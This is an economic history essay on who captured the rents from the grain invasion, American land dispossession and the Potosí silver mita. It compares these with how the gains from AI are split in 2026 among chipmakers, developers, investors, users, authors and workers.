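Machinery doesn't seem to explain why labourers left the wheat counties. Machines that made grain cheaper to grow should have encouraged farmers to plant more of it, but between 1871 and 1901 the area under cereals shrank by 29 per cent while permanent pasture grew by 35 per cent. Local factories don't explain it either, because the share of jobs in manufacturing changed by similar amounts in wheat and grass areas.

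Heblich and colleagues estimate absolute gains and losses with a simulation that lowers only the price of grain. Rents fall by up to 10 per cent in the parishes best suited to wheat and rise by up to 10 per cent in those least suited to it. Western landlords gain because workers leaving the east move in and need housing. The simulation holds the price of livestock products constant, so it omits any harm from imported meat and butter.

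In Heblich and colleagues' presentation of the research, which uses slightly different assumptions, workers end up about 4 per cent better off on average over the whole period, a modest gain for such a large fall in the price of wheat. In the far east of England, farm labourers' share of all jobs fell by more than 20 percentage points between 1851 and 1901, compared with less than 10 in the far west. More people in the wheat areas claimed poor relief after repeal. The difference narrowed somewhat in the last two decades of the century, probably because so many labourers had left by then. More than two thirds of moves between parishes covered less than 50 kilometres. Cheaper bread helped labourers who found work in nearby towns more than those who stayed behind without a job and had little money to buy it.

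### Why cheap bread could lower wages

*The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (O'Rourke 1997) measures the effect of cheap grain in several European countries. Cheap grain lowered rents throughout Europe. It raised real wages in Britain but lowered them elsewhere.

Whether cheap grain left urban workers better off probably depended on how many people worked on farms. Suppose a family earns 100 and spends 30 on bread. If bread becomes a third cheaper, the family saves 10. It is still 5 better off if competition from former farm workers cuts its income to 95, but 5 worse off if its income falls to 85. Agriculture produced only 23 per cent of Britain's national income in 1851, so British towns had fewer displaced workers to absorb, relative to their size, than towns in more agricultural countries.

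The result for other countries is less certain than the one for Britain. O'Rourke and Williamson report that price convergence with America raised real wages in their simulations of Sweden. They looked at commodity prices in general, while O'Rourke looked at grain, which may explain the difference.

### Tariffs and butter

Germany imposed a duty of one mark per 100 kilograms of wheat or rye in 1879 and raised it to five marks by 1887. France charged three francs on the same amount of wheat from 1885 and seven from 1894. O'Rourke finds that protection raised rents, though the amount varied by country.

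A grain tariff benefits landowners mainly at the expense of people who buy bread. For example, a country might eat 100 sacks of grain, of which it grows 60 and imports 40. If the world price falls from 10 to 7 and the government adds a duty of 2, grain sells for 9. Buyers then pay 200 more than they would under free trade, of which farmers receive 120 and the treasury 80. Because farmers compete to rent land, much of their 120 goes to landowners.

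Denmark kept its ports open. Danish farmers had exported grain, and a tariff does little for exporters, who have to accept the world price. They switched to buying cheap foreign grain as feed and selling butter and bacon, much of it to Britain, so the fall in grain prices that ruined wheat growers lowered their costs. Cooperative creameries, which spread from 1882, let small farmers share expensive equipment.

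### Which landowners could defend their rents

Wealth alone does not explain which landowners got protection. In 1876, estates of more than 1,000 acres held about 80 per cent of the land in Great Britain, but their owners failed to bring back the Corn Laws. They had lost the argument over protection before the worst of the competition arrived. Restoring it would have raised the price of bread for a mostly urban population, against the wishes of manufacturers who had campaigned for repeal.

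Prussia's great landowners had better allies. German iron and steel producers wanted protection from British competition, and the two groups supported each other's tariffs in 1879. In both Germany and France, large numbers of small farmers could also vote, and many believed a tariff would help them.

Another explanation, from O'Rourke, is that cheap grain was a different shock in each country. Grain prices converged dramatically between Britain and America, but much less between America and the rest of Europe. If cheap grain also reduced wages on the Continent, many workers there had a reason to support the landlords, or at least to oppose them less fiercely than British workers did. This can explain only part of the difference in policy, because the smaller price convergence was itself partly a result of tariffs, which kept continental prices from falling as far as British ones.

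Tariffs did not fully shelter the German countryside. Bräuer and Kersting (2024), in *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation*, find that the grain invasion reduced the employment rate and total income in Prussia, but not income per head. If a district has 100 people earning 10 each and 20 of them leave, its total income drops from 1,000 to 800 while the average stays at 10. An earlier version, by Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting (2021), *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization*, describes workers moving to booming cities. Bräuer and Kersting think this migration is also why they find no political polarisation. An estate owner could not follow his workers without selling his land, and American wheat had already lowered its price.

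## Dispossession and forced labour

The American wheat that reduced Prussian landowners' rents grew on land that Native nations had once owned. Much of the silver that raised European prices came from a mountain where drafted villagers had to dig. Settlers and mine owners gained, partly at the expense of these nations and villagers.

A discovery adds to what people have, while a seizure only moves it from one holder to another. The two often happened together. Native Californians had made little use of the gold in the Sierra Nevada, so digging it up was mostly a discovery, but the miners also seized the streams and oak woods that fed those people. Underpaid forced labour is also a seizure. If a man would willingly dig silver for five coins a day and an official makes him do it for two, three coins of the mine's daily profit are taken from him.

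### Sellers who could not refuse

The United States acquired much Native land by treaty and usually paid something for it. A British proclamation of 1763 had made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Indigenous land, and the federal government later claimed the same exclusive right. The rule stopped settlers from making doubtful private purchases, but it also meant that a Native nation that wanted to sell could not seek a better offer from another buyer.

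The price a seller will accept depends on what will happen if he refuses. Suppose a valley is worth 100 to the nation that lives there. If the nation can refuse and keep the valley, it won't sell for less than 100. If refusal brings a 70 per cent chance that squatters and soldiers will seize the valley anyway, the nation may accept 30. The buyer has then gained 70 from the threat, even though the nation agreed to the sale. Treaty terms did worsen for Native nations as settlers moved closer and the government grew stronger.

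The policy of moving eastern Native nations beyond the Mississippi began long before the Cherokee removal, the best-known case. Thomas Jefferson proposed such an exchange of land in 1803, according to *Trails of Tears, Plural*, an essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities. *Cherokee Emigration* (Duffield, 2002) lists pressures on the Cherokee including a growing white population that wanted land, the rediscovery of gold in the Cherokee Nation, and the dispute over states' rights.

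Under an 1835 treaty, the Cherokee received $5 million for about 7.9 million acres in four states. That is 63 cents an acre, or about $100 for 160 acres. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that a 160-acre plot from Georgia's lottery was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850. The comparison is rough, because the Georgia figures are for a later date and the land in the other states may have been worth less.

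Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, put the total cost of removal at about $9.24 million in 1838 dollars. The largest loss to the Cherokee was the value of land they were not paid for, followed by lost harvests and then by deaths. Relative to annual income, the burden was heavier than any major war placed on the American population. Taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total. Gregg and Wishart also estimate that removal killed at least 1,000 fewer people than the usual figure of 4,000.

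Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found that most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed. This contradicts the claim by supporters of removal that the Cherokee had made little economic progress and needed to get away from white people to make any. Gregg (2003) compared Cherokee farms with those of the white farmers who later worked the same land, and found that an additional adult added about as much to output on both. If so, the change of owners did little to make farm labour more productive, and much of what the settlers gained was a transfer from the Cherokee. The settlers may still have raised total output by farming more acres.

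### Allotment and the burden of proof

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide the reservations that Native nations still held into private plots for individual members. The government could then open the remaining land to settlers. Suppose a reservation of 100,000 acres has 200 households. At 160 acres each, they receive 32,000 acres, and the other 68,000 become "surplus". If the land is worth $5 an acre and the government pays $1.25, the nation loses $255,000, even though every household now has a farm. The plots in Oklahoma's 1901 lottery came from reservations that the government had broken up under the Act.

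Many households later lost their farms as well. Once the government lifted its restrictions on a plot, the owner could sell it cheaply or lose it over unpaid taxes. Allotment also weakened the nations as governments, because a nation could hardly enforce its own laws on a reservation where settlers held most of the land. Allotment lasted until 1934.

Most Native people in California received no payment for their land. Federal agents negotiated treaties with many nations in 1851 and 1852, but the Senate refused to ratify them. The Native population fell from about 150,000 before the gold rush to about 30,000 by 1870, according to the historian Benjamin Madley. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths. Madley estimates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native people from 1846 to 1873, though older estimates are lower. An 1850 state law let white residents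 take custody of Native children and use their labour, and let courts hire out Native adults convicted of vagrancy.

The Californios held written titles to ranches that Spain and Mexico had granted on land that belonged to Native people. The United States had promised to respect those titles when it made peace with Mexico, but in 1851 Congress required everyone with a Spanish or Mexican grant to prove it before a commission. Land without an approved claim became public. Owners often had only a rough sketch map to show their boundaries. Most claims eventually succeeded, but the cases could go on for years in the federal courts. Meanwhile, squatters occupied the land, and owners who had cattle but little cash paid their lawyers with land, so a family could win its case and still lose most of its ranch.

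### The draft for Potosí

Potosí had plenty of silver but too few miners. Disease, war and social disruption had killed between a third and nine tenths of the people in Indigenous Mexico and Peru. The range is wide because historians disagree about the size of the original population.

In 1573 Peru's viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, introduced a labour draft called the *mita* to restore silver output to its level in the 1550s, when the miners had been free workers. More than 200 communities had to keep a seventh of their adult men at the mines (Dell 2010, *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*). The draft assigned 14,181 men to the silver mines of Potosí and 3,280 to the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way. If a community could not supply its men, its leaders had to pay enough silver to hire replacements.

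Toledo borrowed the name and principle of his labour draft from the Incas, but Inca mines had generally drawn workers from neighbouring provinces for a month at a time. His draft lasted a year, with two weeks of rest after each week of work, and each man was supposed to serve once every seven years. Abad and Maurer report in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (2021) that the pay barely covered subsistence and that men who missed their production quotas often suffered physical punishment.

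A man could escape the mita, the labour draft, by moving to another community, where the law exempted him as an outsider, but he gave up his land by leaving. The community of Parinacochas paid extra tribute for an exemption, and those of Jauja and Puno stopped work until officials gave in. The mita supplied far fewer men than the official quotas required by the time the government abolished it in 1812.

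### Why Mexican mines paid wages

Mexico's population had also collapsed, yet its northern silver mines relied mostly on free workers. Hardly anyone lived around Zacatecas when the Spanish arrived, and there was no Inca-style labour draft to take over. Officials tried to impose one and failed. Spaniards who held *encomiendas*, royal grants of the right to collect tribute and labour from particular Indigenous communities, were reluctant to send their workers hundreds of miles to somebody else's mine. Those who did send workers charged at least as much as a free worker earned.

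Mine owners also considered using African slaves. In the early seventeenth century a slave cost as much as a free worker earned in three to five years, and around 1600 slaves made up only about 6 per cent of the mining workforce at Zacatecas. Owners could motivate free workers by letting them keep a share of the ore they dug above a quota. This incentive mattered most where the ore was rich and an overseer could not easily tell how hard a man was working.

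Pedro Romero de Terreros, who was reopening a silver mine in central Mexico in 1759, got permission to draft up to a tenth of the men within 30 miles. Draftees were good enough for digging tunnels, because an overseer only had to check that each man had filled ten bags with rock. The mine itself needed skilled workers, who refused to work beside forced labourers, so Romero soon stopped using the draft.

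Free workers seem to have received a larger share of the gains from the boom. Arroyo Abad and Palma compare silver output with the wages of unskilled labourers in Mexico City and Lima over most of the colonial period. When output was 10 per cent higher, the next year's wages in Mexico City were about 5 per cent higher and prices 3 per cent higher. In Lima, wages and prices were each only about 1 per cent higher. These figures are weak evidence of what miners earned, because the mines were far from both cities. The Mexican pattern also disappears after 1698.

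### Did the mita leave Peru poorer?

To test whether the districts that sent men to the mines are still poorer today, Dell compares districts close to either side of the mita boundary. She uses a stretch in southern Peru where altitude, language and the tax assessments of 1572 were similar on both sides. Comparing all the mita districts with the rest of Peru would be misleading, because officials chose high places within reach of the mines. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably an effect of the draft.

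She finds that households inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less in 2001, and that stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children there. The table shows her estimates for districts within 100 kilometres of the boundary, converted into percentages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Each row controls differently for the gradual effects of location.

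| Location measured by | Household consumption | Stunted children, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | −25% (−49 to +11) | +7 (−1 to +15) |
| Distance to Potosí | −29% (−40 to −15) | +8 (+4 to +12) |
| Distance to the boundary | −24% (−35 to −12) | +7 (+3 to +12) |

The estimates agree closely, but the most flexible method, in the first row, cannot rule out a zero effect. The stunting data are more reliable than the consumption data because they cover 289 districts and nearly 159,000 children, while the consumption data cover only 71 districts.

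In Dell's explanation, colonial officials discouraged large estates, or haciendas, in mita districts because estate owners would have competed for workers. Outside these districts, powerful landowners had secure titles and lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. Inside them, villages held land in common until Peru abolished that system after independence without giving peasants enforceable titles. Large landowners therefore appear beneficial, but only in comparison with peasants who had no protection.

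Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history*, dispute the result. They traced 500 Indigenous settlements across Peru and found that forced labour did grave harm, but that its effects had nearly vanished before the end of the colonial period. Populations under the mita or encomienda shrank relative to others for about a century and then recovered. They found no lasting effect on literacy, landownership, roads or the brightness of night-time lights, a common stand-in for economic activity.

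In *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), Abad and Maurer object mainly to Dell's boundary. Dell identified the colonial provinces that sent workers and matched them to modern districts. Abad and Maurer argue that a province had no fixed edge because it consisted of the places where its people lived at the time. Their map shows drafted and exempt settlements mixed together. They also point out that Dell's evidence of banditry comes entirely from inside her boundary, so it cannot show that there was less banditry outside.

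Errors in the map do not by themselves explain Dell's result, because random mistakes hide a difference more often than they create one. If drafted districts were 30 per cent poorer but a tenth of the districts on each side were mislabelled, each group would include some districts from the other, and the measured gap would shrink to about 24 per cent. If Abad and Maurer are right, something else must differ across Dell's line, and they have not shown what it is. They also did not test household consumption or children's height, the two outcomes on which her main finding rests.

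Two later studies support a lasting effect. Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse*, use differences in today's surnames to argue that the draft devastated the native-born male population through death and flight. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, find that the disadvantage of mita districts grew over the previous two decades, although cash payments to poor families removed it for some households. Both studies compare places inside and outside the mita area, so a faulty map could affect them too.

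The mita severely harmed the people who lived under it, but whether their districts are still poorer is less certain. Such harm does not always leave a place poorer in the long run. *Encomienda, the colonial state, and long-run development in Colombia* (Faguet, Matajira and Sánchez, 2025) finds that places with encomiendas in 1560 have better outcomes today, though the encomienda system killed many Indigenous people and drove others to flee.

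### Domar's argument

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why rulers introduce slavery or serfdom in some places and not in others. His argument starts from Ricardo's point that land earns no rent while good land is plentiful.

Suppose any family can clear a farm and grow 100 sacks of grain a year. Nobody will work for less than 100 sacks, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left, so the country consists mostly of family farms. A few employers with unusually good land, skill or equipment can still make a profit, but a good worker can save up and leave to start his own farm.

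A government may want to support a class of landowners who do not work, perhaps because it needs them as soldiers. Giving them all the land would achieve little, because labour would still be scarce and landowners competing for workers would push pay back towards 100 sacks. The government also has to take away the workers' right to leave. If a family needs 40 sacks to live, its lord can then keep the other 60. Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can coexist, but never all three.

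In this example, land is plentiful and the labour needed to work it is scarce, so free workers capture the gain. If workers are coerced, someone else captures it. The scarcity of labour gives landowners a reason to use force, but politics determines whether they can.

Slavery can persist even where free workers are more productive. If a free worker produces 120 and earns 100, while an enslaved worker produces 100 and costs 40 to maintain, the employer keeps 20 and the slave owner keeps 60. Freeing the enslaved worker would raise output by 20 but cost the owner 40. Domar thinks population growth is more likely to end slavery, because it eventually pushes the wages of free workers down to about 40, when owning people is no longer profitable.

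Other economic historians argued that labour scarcity instead makes coercion harder, because workers have more places to run to and rival employers will take them in. Abad and Maurer cite a later model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky in which scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion.

| Place | Reason labour was scarce | What the authorities did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potosí from 1573 | Epidemics | Drafted villagers | Forced labour, which later weakened |
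| Northern Mexico | Epidemics and few inhabitants | Tried to draft workers and failed | Mostly wage labour |
| Russia, about 1550–1650 | War and migration to new land | Banned peasants from moving | Serfdom |
| American South | Plentiful farmland | Enforced slavery | Plantations |
| American North | Plentiful farmland | Did not build farming on slavery | Mostly family farms |
| England after 1348 | The Black Death | Made half-hearted attempts at control | Serfdom did not return |

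Russia is Domar's best case because the timing fits. Peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with estates. But its conquests along the Volga opened better land, and peasants left for it. Magnates also lured workers away from the soldiers' estates. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from leaving, and it gradually did.

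The United States fits Domar's theory less neatly. He says the South matches it with "embarrassing simplicity", but he cannot fully explain why northern farmers, who also had plenty of land, used so few slaves. He suggests that southern crops kept workers busy for more of the year, and wonders whether slavery would have been profitable in the North at all. England more clearly contradicts any theory based on labour scarcity alone. Domar thinks landowners there could not unite because those who had lost most of their tenants wanted other landowners' tenants to be free to move.

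Potosí and northern Mexico both produced silver for the Spanish Crown after similar epidemics. Mine owners in both places wanted cheap labour, but only Peru had a labour draft, the mita, that the Spanish could adapt. The comparison supports Domar's view that employers' ability to force people to work depends on politics. The later decline of the mita supports his critics, because growing towns and farms offered fugitives a living. Domar's theory explains why employers want to use force better than it predicts whether they will succeed.

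### Counting the losses

When a mine uses forced labour, part of its profit comes from underpaying the workers. Suppose Potosí silver is worth 100, draftees receive 20, and other costs come to 30. The mine owner and the Crown, which took a royalty, share the remaining 50. If free workers would have demanded 50 instead of 20, then 30 of that surplus is a transfer from the draftees and only 20 is resource rent. If free workers would have demanded 80, the silver cost 110 to produce, more than it was worth, and mining it was profitable only because of the draft.

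Hornbeck and Logan's *One Giant Leap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to slavery in the United States. An enslaved worker might grow cotton worth 100 and cost his owner 100, counting food and the yearly cost of the purchase price. If the labour and conditions harm the worker by the equivalent of 250, the result is a net loss of 150, and even giving him everything he produced would not compensate him. Once free, he might produce only 70, with time and effort he values at 70. Output falls by 30, but the net loss of 150 ends.

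About four million people were enslaved in the United States just before the Civil War. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that the gains from freeing them were equivalent to a 4 to 35 per cent rise in economy-wide productivity. The low figure is based on the extra pay that freed people demanded to work in closely driven gangs. Higher figures are based on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the risks people accept for money. If workers want $1,000 more to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, the value is $1 million.

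Deaths are only the third-largest Cherokee loss in Gregg and Wishart's accounts, and a higher dollar value on each life would raise their rank. Hornbeck and Logan leave out moral costs. A nation's right to make its own laws also has no market price.

The market price of land probably understates what dispossessed people lost, because it comes from sales by willing owners. The Cherokee fought their eviction in court for years, so many of them presumably valued their homes above any offer a buyer would have made.

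## Who is capturing the gains from AI so far

Artificial intelligence is increasing the supply of mental work, such as writing software and drafting contracts. AI developers train models on large amounts of text and other data, then charge people to use them. Both training and use require compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. The change has come more slowly than a gold strike and is far from over, so those profiting in late 2026 may not be those who eventually capture the rent.

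### Comparing AI with silver, gold and land

| | Silver | Gold | Frontier land | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found or produced | Found, then mined | Found, then mined | Already there | Produced |
| Goods or money | Mostly money | Mostly money | Goods | Services |
| Who could exclude others | Miners with recognised claims | Nobody at first | The government, then owners | Developers, but only from their own models |
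| What stayed scarce | Labour, mercury | Labour at first, water, town lots | Good sites, transport | Chips, memory, power, sites, specialists |
| How fast rivals could enter | Years | Months | Years | Months with a downloaded model, years with new data centres |
| Effect on the value of labour | Raised demand for it | Raised demand for it | Raised demand for it | May raise or replace it |

A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and using it does not wear it out. Each running copy needs compute, but companies can build more of it. Shortages in AI therefore tend to attract new supply, whereas the silver mines at Potosí held a fixed amount of ore, which mining used up.

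AI also differs from silver because it is useful in itself. A greater supply of competent legal advice helps the people who receive it, whereas extra coins do not enlarge a harvest. In this respect, the closest match is cheap American grain, which benefited Europe's bread buyers at the expense of its landowners.

A miner's claim covered the ore itself, but an AI developer can't stop a rival from training a similar model. It can keep its own model private and charge for every use. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

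The comparison is weakest on labour. Mining silver and gold and farming new land all required more workers, so employers had to raise wages or force people to work. AI can do some of the work itself, so the three older booms provide little evidence about how it will affect wages.

### Chips, memory, power and specialists

Nvidia, which sells the scarce chips that AI depends on, is the clearest winner so far. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for 93 per cent of that revenue. Some of the profit repays years of research, so it is not all rent. But Nvidia doubled its sales in a year while charging about four times what its products cost to supply, which suggests that buyers had few good alternatives.

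Makers of memory chips have gained as well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that prices have climbed for data-centre inputs such as memory. The New York Fed (2026) reports that these costs are now raising the prices of consumer electronics. People who never use AI may therefore pay more for laptops.

The supply of electricity and land is harder to expand quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, a third of it for property and power infrastructure. He considers reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's growth as better models and chips. If a campus would earn $500 million a year above its costs, its developer would pay up to $500 million extra for a site where power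 is available a year sooner. The site's owner gains as Ricardo's landlord does.

Buyers also pay more for compute that is already running. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Experienced AI researchers take years to train, so they should be able to bargain for some of the rent. The New York Fed lists specialised labour alongside chips and power grids as a use of the roughly $300 billion that six major AI firms committed in 2025, but that total does not show how much went on pay. A rough estimate for one company comes from the gap between Anthropic's official and adjusted operating results, which implies that it paid staff about $1 billion in shares in the third quarter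 of 2026, on top of their salaries.

Suppliers can lose this kind of advantage quickly. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, the technology entrepreneur and investor Alvin Graylin (2026) gives the example of Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom. Cisco became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, but its shares then fell by more than 85 per cent in two years and did not regain their peak until December 2025, although the internet kept growing. Graylin presents this as a warning to AI developers, but Cisco is a closer match for Nvidia because it sold equipment.

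### Developers sell more but keep little

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, but its costs rose faster than its sales during the summer.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
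| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. The adjusted margin excludes these charges and share-based pay, and shows that customers pay more than it costs to serve them. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute.

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, to secure cheaper capacity. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Jeong (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the company must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The company points out that its revenue grew by 1,127 per cent in a year while its compute and infrastructure costs grew by 382 per cent. It can afford the commitments if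 growth continues at anything like that pace, but if growth stalls, it will owe money for capacity it cannot fill.

Investors have already gained a great deal. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, rose in value. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss to the company, but it is a gain for the noteholders. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company's market value at the debut was $1.5 trillion.

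To give an investor who pays that price a 5 per cent return, the company would need to make a profit of $75 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue. The windfall goes to those who owned the shares before the sale, just as it goes to the seller when a mining claim is sold at full price.

The large technology companies that build data centres are also spending ahead of their income. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with this spending. Some of the technology companies' recent profit depends on the AI developers' share prices. Graylin reports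 that stakes in private AI companies supplied nearly 60 per cent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. These gains would reverse if investors lost confidence, even if people kept using AI as much as before.

### What users gain

A user gains the difference between what an AI service is worth to her and what she pays. If a shopkeeper would pay up to $50 for advice on a lease and a model provides it for 50 cents, she is $49.50 better off, but GDP includes only the 50 cents.

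Falling prices are the best evidence that users are gaining. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Graylin reports that the price per token for a given quality of model is falling more than tenfold a year. The newest models remain expensive, so people who always buy the best model benefit mainly from better answers rather than lower prices. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million tokens of output and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25, while the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 87 cents.

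Graylin also describes a Stanford study he co-authored of 51 uses of AI in business. Productivity rose by a median of 71 per cent where AI systems worked alone and referred only difficult cases to people, and by 30 per cent where people had to approve the work. The employer receives this gain first, and competition may later pass it on to customers. But the study selected successful projects, so it overstates the typical gain, just as stories of the gold rush's famous shopkeepers overstate how well a typical shopkeeper did.

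The total benefit to consumers is much harder to estimate. Graylin cites research that found better smartphone cameras alone added about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth, none of which appears in GDP. Smith (2026) argues in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that AI's benefits reach well beyond a few oligarchs, and cites the large gains other researchers found from online shopping and home internet access. These studies show that GDP can miss benefits from a new technology, but they do not measure the benefit from AI.

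### Authors as earlier claimants

Authors already had a claim on their books and articles when AI developers needed them to train models. Developers often used them without asking or paying. Unlike a Californio family that lost its ranch to squatters and lawyers, a novelist still has her book after a developer copies it. But she may lose a fee for the copying, and some sales if the model's writing competes with hers.

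US law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use". The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two judges in California accepted this defence from AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

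Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The payment equals about eight days of the company's third-quarter revenue and a thousandth of its stock market value. The money compensates for the piracy, so it does not show what permission to train on the books would have cost.

Even if courts required permission, most authors would have little bargaining power, because a developer can do without any single book. An organisation that licensed millions of works together could ask for much more.

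### Workers and the wider economy

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the construction. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, so much of the extra production takes place abroad, as it did when Spain spent its silver on foreign cloth. The rise in share prices that accompanied the construction also encourages shareholders to spend more. With that included, he estimates that GDP is about 0.6 per cent higher and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower.

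Some people lose from this extra spending. The US economy was already near full employment, so Furman expects the spending to push up interest rates and hold back housebuilding. If the gains in share prices disappeared, much of the extra GDP could disappear too. His estimate excludes any improvement in productivity, and he calls the signs of such an improvement "debatable and not large".

Carollo and colleagues also find that AI has had little effect on productivity, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. The effects on employment are small and mixed. But small overall effects can hide larger losses for particular groups. Graylin cites a Stanford study in which early-career workers were already losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI.

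Labour's share of US income fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to official figures cited in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) also reports the record low. Most of that fall can't be due to AI, because it took place over 25 years and Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had little effect on workers so far.

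After-tax corporate profits rose by 113 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the technology policy institute ITIF, defends this trend, arguing that companies need to retain more of their earnings to invest. Whether workers benefit depends on whether the investment makes their labour more valuable or replaces it.

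### Will the developers' rent last?

According to Graylin, many AI companies and their investors expect the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to capture close to the value of all white-collar work, about $30 trillion a year worldwide. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Graylin thinks this windfall won't materialize because rivals will soon offer models that are nearly as good, cheap open-weight models will be good enough for most tasks, and customers will switch.

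He has some evidence that customers switch models. On a 2025 leaderboard from Cursor, a programming tool, the top model changed almost every month. At the end of May 2026, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, were Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to change models, so this sample likely overstates how many customers would switch.

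Anthropic's results only partly support his argument. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, a substantial sum but only a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Customers were still paying for Claude when DeepSeek's model cost less than a twenty-eighth as much per token, which very few would have done if they considered the two interchangeable.

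Higher costs have hurt Anthropic's profits more than price cuts have. When a developer cuts prices, its customers gain the rent it gives up, but when rivals bid up the price of compute, that rent goes to chip owners or pays for new data centres that may stand half empty. Spending on rival projects can use up the rent instead of transferring it to someone else, as happened on the goldfields.

The opposing argument is that a lead can grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, models two competing economies after one gains an early lead in AGI. Better AI lets the leader deploy more of it, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But the follower can copy the leader's technology and build its own data centres.

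Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions about the strength of each effect. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The leader stayed ahead in the rest, but by an average of only about 30 per cent.

These proportions depend on the range of assumptions that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important assumption is whether better AI speeds up its own improvement. Leaving the other effects aside, a 10 per cent lead in technology grows to about 17 per cent after a year at one end of his range, and copying cuts it to about 7 per cent at the other. He drew values evenly from this range, so about five eighths of the simulations included self-improvement.

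| Type of simulation | Approximate number | Reached a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own improvement | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) |
| AI does not speed up its own improvement | 1,500 | 82 (5%) |

Without self-improvement, then, extreme dominance is rare even in this model. The high end of the range also assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives after rivals copy the rest. Graylin argues that rivals copy faster than developers expect, and so disagrees with that assumption but not with the model's logic.

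Both could also be right, because Sytsma models countries and Graylin discusses companies. If five American developers had similar models far ahead of everyone else's, the United States could pull away from other countries while competition among the five kept their profits low. If only one company had a self-improving model, competition might not limit its profits in this way. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and works reliably, neither of which is true yet.

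### If machines replace labour

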